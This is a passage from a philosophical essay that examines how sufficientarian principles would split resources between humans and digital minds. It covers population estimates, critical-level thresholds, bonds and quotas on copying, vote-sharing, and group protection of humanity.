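If the shortfalls are measured in dollars instead, the squared rule would take the same number of dollars from everyone. A cut of about $8 would be a tenth of a digital mind's income but less than a thousandth of a human's. This would protect humans very well, but it is hard to justify because it would treat the loss of $83 as equally serious for a human, who would barely notice it, and for a digital mind, which would stop running.

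Lexical priority protected humans against policy B because the beings whose claims were weighed against theirs already had enough. It does not protect humans in this way against digital minds that are below their own threshold. It can also threaten the human share before resources run out, because any digital mind's shortfall takes priority over everything humans have above their threshold. If output grew a millionfold, the split would give each human about $1.4 million a year. All but the first $10,000 of that could bring more than 17,000 digital minds per human from nothing to the threshold, and lexical priority would require this if no one else could pay.

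Super-beneficiaries would be the obvious people to ask for resources first, since the split gives them 9,999 times as much as humans. This is a reasonable defence of the human surplus, but the split covers only humans and super-beneficiaries. There might also be trillions of digital minds that are neither unusually efficient nor well off, and a sufficientarian would have to provide for them before allowing anyone a surplus.

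### How many digital minds there might be

Whether this is a practical problem depends on how many digital minds there will be. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and asked about those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate of the chance that such minds would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

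The participants then had to estimate how quickly the total welfare capacity of digital minds would grow, assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to that of | Median estimate | Mean, excluding "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
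| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are so much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who regard digital minds as plausible and important are probably overrepresented in the survey. The assumption that someone creates a digital mind by 2040 favours fast growth, since it implies that digital minds are fairly easy to make.

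If the median is right, and each digital mind has about the same welfare capacity as a human, there would be a trillion of them ten years after the first. A floor of $83 for each would cost about as much as a $10,000 floor for every human. The two floors together would take about 1.4 times today's output. Ordinary economic growth could just about cover this in ten years, but it would leave no surplus.

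Model-based estimates for the next few decades are lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines two approaches. One estimates demand by guessing how quickly people would adopt digital minds for uses such as virtual friends, secretaries and robot workers. The other estimates supply from trends in the production and efficiency of AI chips. The report concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude.

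Even the high estimates mostly stay below the limit in the first row of the feasibility table. The upper end of the demand model's range is about 91 billion digital minds in 2050, and an optimistic version of the supply model gives about 280 billion. But the optimistic version assumes that digital minds use only 0.1% of the available computing power. If they used 10%, there would be about 28 trillion, more than an economy ten times the size of today's could support at $83 each. Chips would probably be plentiful enough by then, though, that each digital mind would cost less than $83.

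Shiller counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious, so his figures are not estimates of how many beings have a claim to enough. He also counts from the user's point of view, so one model that plays a hundred virtual friends on the same cluster of chips counts as a hundred minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out a similar problem with exact copies, which is that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the original. A sufficientarian has to settle this before counting anyone, because a thousand identical copies could have a thousand claims or only one.

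The numbers could therefore be far too high or far too low. At best, they make it seem unlikely that digital minds will reach the limit by 2050 if people build them mainly to serve human customers. They are a poor guide to what would happen if digital minds copied themselves for their own reasons.

### Minds that nobody has created yet

Giving every digital mind enough would be much easier if nobody created more minds than the economy could support. A theory of sufficiency must then cover whether creating another mind makes things better or worse. Rules for ranking outcomes in a fixed population lead to very different answers when the population can grow.

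Under the headcount rule, every new mind with enough counts as an improvement, and a new mind without enough does no harm. Existing humans would have to compete with minds that nobody has created yet. Even taking all the money in one human's account to create 120 digital minds with enough would count as an improvement. Counting the proportion of beings with enough isn't much better, because adding vast numbers of contented minds could hide a destitute human population.

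A rule that only minimises shortfalls has the opposite fault. It gives no value to new minds above the threshold and counts any new mind below it as making things worse. An empty world has no shortfalls, so this rule would rank it above any world where even one being falls short.

Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, characterise principles that measure each person's gains and losses from a threshold. Some population theories use a critical level, which is the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Critical-level sufficientarianism puts this level at the sufficiency threshold. In the lexical rule with two sums, the simplest version is

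L(u) = Σ (uᵢ − θ), over beings with uᵢ < θ

M(u) = Σ (uᵢ − θ), over beings with uᵢ ≥ θ

As before, L comes first and M breaks ties. With a threshold of 100, adding a mind at 99 lowers L by 1 and makes things worse. Adding a mind at 100 changes nothing. Adding one at 130 doesn't change L but raises M by 30, which makes things better if nobody else is affected.

This encourages copying much less than the headcount rule does. Suppose a budget can support a hundred digital minds at exactly the threshold of 100, and a mind's level rises in proportion to its resources. Creating all hundred adds nothing to M, since none of them is above the threshold. Creating fifty at 200 adds 5,000, and creating one at 10,000 adds 9,900. The rule would favour a few extremely well-off minds over many with barely enough. If extra welfare counted for less the more a mind already had, the rule would favour something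 in between.

Critical-level sufficientarianism also avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that a very large population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody lives extremely well. If digital minds were easy to copy, such a large population could actually be created. Under critical-level sufficientarianism, lives barely worth living are below the threshold, so adding them makes things worse.

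But the rule also has disturbing implications. Suppose that a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Creating 200 minds at 99 lowers L by 200, while creating one mind at −10 lowers it by only 110. So under this rule it would be better to create one mind whose life was worse than nothing than 200 whose lives were very good but slightly below the threshold. Population ethicists call this the sadistic conclusion. A lower threshold makes it less troubling, but then creating enormous numbers of minds with rather poor lives could count as an improvement.

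Lexical priority causes another problem. Suppose a project would create a trillion flourishing digital minds and, because of a fault, one at 99, below the threshold. That shortfall lowers L, so under lexical priority the project makes things worse. Neither large projects nor human parents can guarantee that nothing will go wrong, so the rule, taken strictly, would count against almost all creation of digital minds and most human births.

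Weighted priority allows some risk. With the weight of 101 that Knight uses in his example, if successful copies end up at 110 and failures at 50, creating copies is an improvement only if fewer than about one in 500 fail. If successful copies reach 10,000, however, it is an improvement even if nearly two thirds fail. A weighted sufficientarian could therefore approve of a great deal of misery to produce super-beneficiaries.

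Perhaps some of these comparisons have no answer, an idea that Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) explore in *Population ethics with thresholds*. They add up how far each person's welfare is above or below a critical level. Their threshold is the margin by which one population's total must exceed that of a population of a different size for the first to count as better, not a level at which anyone has enough. This margin can depend on how much the two populations differ in size.

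With a critical level of 100 and a margin of 20 for each extra mind, adding a mind at 130 makes things better and adding one at 70 makes things worse. Adding one at 110 does neither, and neither does adding a million at 110, because the margin grows with the number of minds. If the margin is instead fixed at 20, adding one mind at 110 still does neither, but adding three makes things better because their combined 30 above the critical level exceeds the margin. A fixed margin would therefore do little to limit the creation of digital minds that can copy themselves in seconds.

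Neither version protects humans who already exist. When two populations are the same size, Bossert and colleagues rank them by total welfare, so replacing each human with a better-off digital mind would be an improvement. Sufficientarianism does better here, because an existing human who dies early may fall below the threshold for a whole life. But it gives no reason to object if every living human has enough and no more humans are born.

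### Bonds, quotas and votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing whether limits on copying discriminate against digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same limits for humans in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would surely restrict the practice, since otherwise some people would have far more children than they could support and bankrupt the welfare system. Societies could set a quota of permits or require would-be parents to post a bond to cover their children's needs.

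A bond fits sufficientarianism well because it is a direct way to keep new minds above the threshold. At a return of 4% a year, about $2,100 would pay for $83 a year indefinitely, so a company that wanted a million new minds would have to set aside $2.1 billion. A quota alone would limit the number of minds but wouldn't ensure that any of them had enough. Even a bond could fail if electricity became more expensive or the threshold rose. A quota would then be a useful second safeguard, if it kept the total well below the feasible limit.

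Bonds would also discourage the rapid turnover that Shulman and Bostrom expect from current software practices. A company could delete a digital mind as soon as a better version appeared and run the replacement on the same hardware. If each mind ran for an hour, a single machine would run 8,760 of them in a year, and all of them could have lived much longer. Someone who thinks an early death is a serious deprivation might say that none had enough. Deleting them wouldn't remove their shortfalls, because each would still have had a short life. If the bond had to cover a full life, companies would have a reason to create fewer minds and keep them running.

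These limits work only before a mind exists. If someone evades them, the new mind isn't to blame and has the same claim to enough as any other. A hostile group could exploit this by creating a billion destitute digital minds and leaving everyone else to pay $83 billion a year to support them. Refusing to pay would punish the victims, but paying would encourage the group to do it again. So a sufficientarian who covers digital minds has reason to support strict control of hardware that could run them, and harsh penalties for people who create minds without providing for them.

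Voting raises a harder conflict. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person might have to share their voting power with their copies, so that no one can win elections by copying themselves. This seems fair to other voters, but a copy with a billionth of a vote has almost no say in how it is governed. If having enough includes some control over one's political environment, as Nussbaum believes, the rule that protects human voters would leave every such copy below the threshold. Limiting the number of copies would avoid this conflict.

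### Protecting humanity as a group

A principle that gives each individual a claim to enough doesn't protect humanity as such. It would allow humans to die out gradually as long as each of them had a good life, and in a severe shortage it might give priority to digital minds because they need fewer resources. Some people will want to add a claim that belongs to humans as a group.

Group prioritarianism is a view of this kind. It adds up the welfare within each group and gives more weight to benefits for the group with less, rather than favouring worse-off individuals. Suppose digital minds get k times as much welfare as humans from any amount of resources, and the value of each group's welfare is the square root of that welfare. The best division then gives humans 1/(k + 1) of the resources. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share is almost exactly 0.01%, as in the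 split. With the ratio of 120 to 1, it is about 0.8%.

This is an unusually direct argument for a small human share, and it works for any number of digital minds. But it depends heavily on the choice of function. If the value of a group's welfare is its logarithm, humans get half of everything. The view also sets shares without regard to whether anybody has enough. With efficiency at 10,000 and output at today's level, the square-root version would give humans 0.01% of output, and they would starve.

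It is also unclear which groups count. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If humans and digital minds form a single group, humans get no extra weight. Arbitrary divisions could even seem to improve the world, because splitting one group in two and slightly oppressing one half can raise the total value. To avoid this, a group prioritarian can say that outcomes containing different groups aren't comparable. But then, on this theory, a world that creates an oppressed group is no worse than one that doesn't.

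A sufficientarian could protect humanity more simply by setting a threshold for populations as well as individuals, as Kyllönen does for species. The threshold might be the number of people that humanity needs to survive with its languages, arts and institutions. If that were a million people, for illustration, supporting them at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, about a hundred-millionth of output after 6,900-fold growth. But this guarantee would do nothing for the rest of the 8.3 billion humans.

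The main objection is that any such rule protects humans better merely because of the group they belong to. At the feasible limit, the $10 billion could instead give 120 million digital minds enough. One argument for protecting groups uses the example of polar bears. Most people would keep a nature reserve for the last hundred bears rather than build a shopping mall there, even if the mall would produce more welfare. But shoppers don't need another mall, and fewer of us would put the bears first if the land could save thousands of starving people. The example is therefore a good reason to protect humanity from digital minds that want a larger surplus, but a much weaker reason to protect it from digital minds that lack enough.

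A defender might answer that every kind of mind should have the same protection. That would satisfy the objection, but engineers could create new kinds as easily as new individuals, so group claims could multiply as quickly as those of copies. To prevent this, the rule would need to cover only kinds that already existed or that others had agreed to create, with a bond large enough for a whole population.

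Humans and digital minds also differ in a way that could justify treating them differently without favouring humans as such. Someone could cheaply store complete copies of the members of a digital kind and run them again when resources were plentiful. A human population can't be paused in this way, so keeping some humans alive during a shortage might be the only way to preserve humanity. This argument wouldn't comfort a digital mind that wanted to go on living now, and it would justify protecting only enough humans to keep humanity going.
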